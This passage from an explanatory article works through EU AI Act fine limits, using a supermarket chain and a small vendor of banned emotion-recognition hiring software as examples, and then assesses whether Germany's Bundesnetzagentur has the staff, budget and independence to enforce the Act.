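F = min(€35 million, 0.07 × T)

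Suppose the supermarket chain has a turnover of €2 billion and the vendor of the ranking program, a small company, has €10 million. The vendor adds emotion recognition for video interviews, and the chain uses it on applicants. Both have broken the workplace ban, since Article 5 covers selling such a system as well as using it. The chain could be fined up to €140 million, because its limit is 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so the vendor could be fined up to €700,000.

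| Breach | Chain, €2 billion turnover | Small vendor, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €700,000 |
| Most other duties | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €20 million | €100,000 |

The chain's maximum fine is two hundred times the vendor's, even though the vendor designed the illegal feature, because fines are measured by turnover. This gives big customers a strong reason to check what they buy. Without the special rule, the vendor could face a single fine of €35 million, three and a half times its annual turnover.

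In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission also wanted authorities to take special account of small mid-caps (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized) when applying penalties. If the lower-figure rule covers a company with a turnover of €150 million, its maximum fine for a banned practice falls from €35 million to €10.5 million.

These are limits, and actual fines may be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally and what it did to repair the damage. Member states decide whether public bodies can be fined.

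Latham & Watkins warned in *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025) that even a failure to train staff could lead to sanctions, though Article 99 sets no specific amount for that. The firm also advised companies with a customer-service chatbot to tell users, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, for example in a visible header. In its view, a link to the company's AI policy isn't enough. The duty to inform users falls on the provider, so it also covers companies that build their own chatbots.

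Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million.

### Whether enforcement will work

Kipker's doubts in the Paypers interview were about the organisations that have to follow the Act. He said that many were not adequately prepared for AI and that fewer than half of German institutions had an AI policy. He gave no source for the figure, and an AI policy is only a rough sign of readiness, since a company with one can still use a banned system and a company without one may use only a spam filter. Despite the interview's headline, he did not predict that the Act would fail. His closest remark to a criticism of the law was that it does not directly address data privacy.

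But a lack of internal rules makes enforcement harder. For example, a supermarket chain that doesn't know which AI tools its branches use can't give the Bundesnetzagentur that information.

He said less about whether the authorities are ready, apart from his remark to Pandagle about the limited capacity of smaller countries. Size doesn't seem to be the only problem, since Germany, the EU's largest member state, missed the AI Act deadline for political reasons. It had also been more than a year late with NIS-2, the cybersecurity directive. In both cases companies had to work out their obligations without a fully functioning national system of supervision.

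The Bundesnetzagentur's budget is another concern. The government's bill, in the version of 13 February 2026 in the Bundestag records, puts the agency's yearly staff costs for its specialist tasks under the law at €3.678 million. At about €90,000 per post, that would pay for roughly forty people to handle complaints, coordinate the other authorities, run a test environment for new AI systems and inspect software in several sectors. They can do useful work on selected cases but can't check every recruitment program on the German market, so much of the enforcement will depend on complaints from applicants, employees and competitors.

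The agency also has to promote the industry it supervises. Its president, Klaus Müller, calls it "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". Advice can prevent breaches, especially at small companies without a legal department. The agency already offers an online tool for estimating a system's risk level. But staff who have helped a start-up develop its product may find it harder to fine that start-up later.

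Practical experience is still very limited. The Bundesnetzagentur has had its powers for four months, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers for about as long. Bergt listed penalties among the rules that would start to matter to AI providers in August 2026. The high-risk duties, which will make up much of the national authorities' work, don't begin until December 2027. Kipker said other countries were watching the test of implementation, which has therefore barely started.
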